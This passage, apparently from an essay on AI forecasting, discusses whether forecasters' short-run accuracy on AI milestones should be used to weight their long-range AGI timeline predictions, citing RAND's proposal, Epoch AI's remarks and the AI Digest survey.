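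This evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant is weaker than it sounds. With at most 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Accuracy over 38 questions also depends a lot on luck. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so overall accuracy might reveal little about someone's grasp of any one risk.

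If accurate and inaccurate participants held about the same long-run views, giving the accurate ones more weight would barely change the pooled forecast.

#### Weighting forecasters by milestones

RAND's report proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and a method for turning each forecaster's record into a weight for their longer-range forecasts. The case for this is that nobody can grade forecasts of AGI before it arrives, and weighting by track record has improved accuracy in other tournaments. The report calls how to extend this to distant questions an open problem, and notes that someone can be well calibrated on questions such as next year's best MMLU score and badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general.

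Even a long record of one-year forecasts doesn't show how well a model forecasts further ahead. The same problem arises with ordinary statistical models. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) notes that the usual Bayes factor compares forecasts only one step ahead, and that accuracy further ahead needs its own comparison. The closest thing to a test of long-run skill is to grade old long-range forecasts over the full period they cover, as the MATH contest's four-year questions allow.

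The choice of milestones matters as much as the weighting formula. Benchmark questions didn't separate the early and late camps in the AI Digest survey. To explain why, Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. The two differ largely over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so weights based on benchmark forecasts could give them about equal influence on the question that divides them.

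A milestone is useful only if the two camps give it clearly different probabilities, because otherwise the result cannot produce a large Bayes factor. Questions about revenue, or about how much work companies hand over to AI, are probably better candidates, though both camps can be wrong about these too. The AI Digest's respondents were unusually optimistic about AI progress, but the leading companies' revenue in 2025 was still almost twice the respondents' median forecast.
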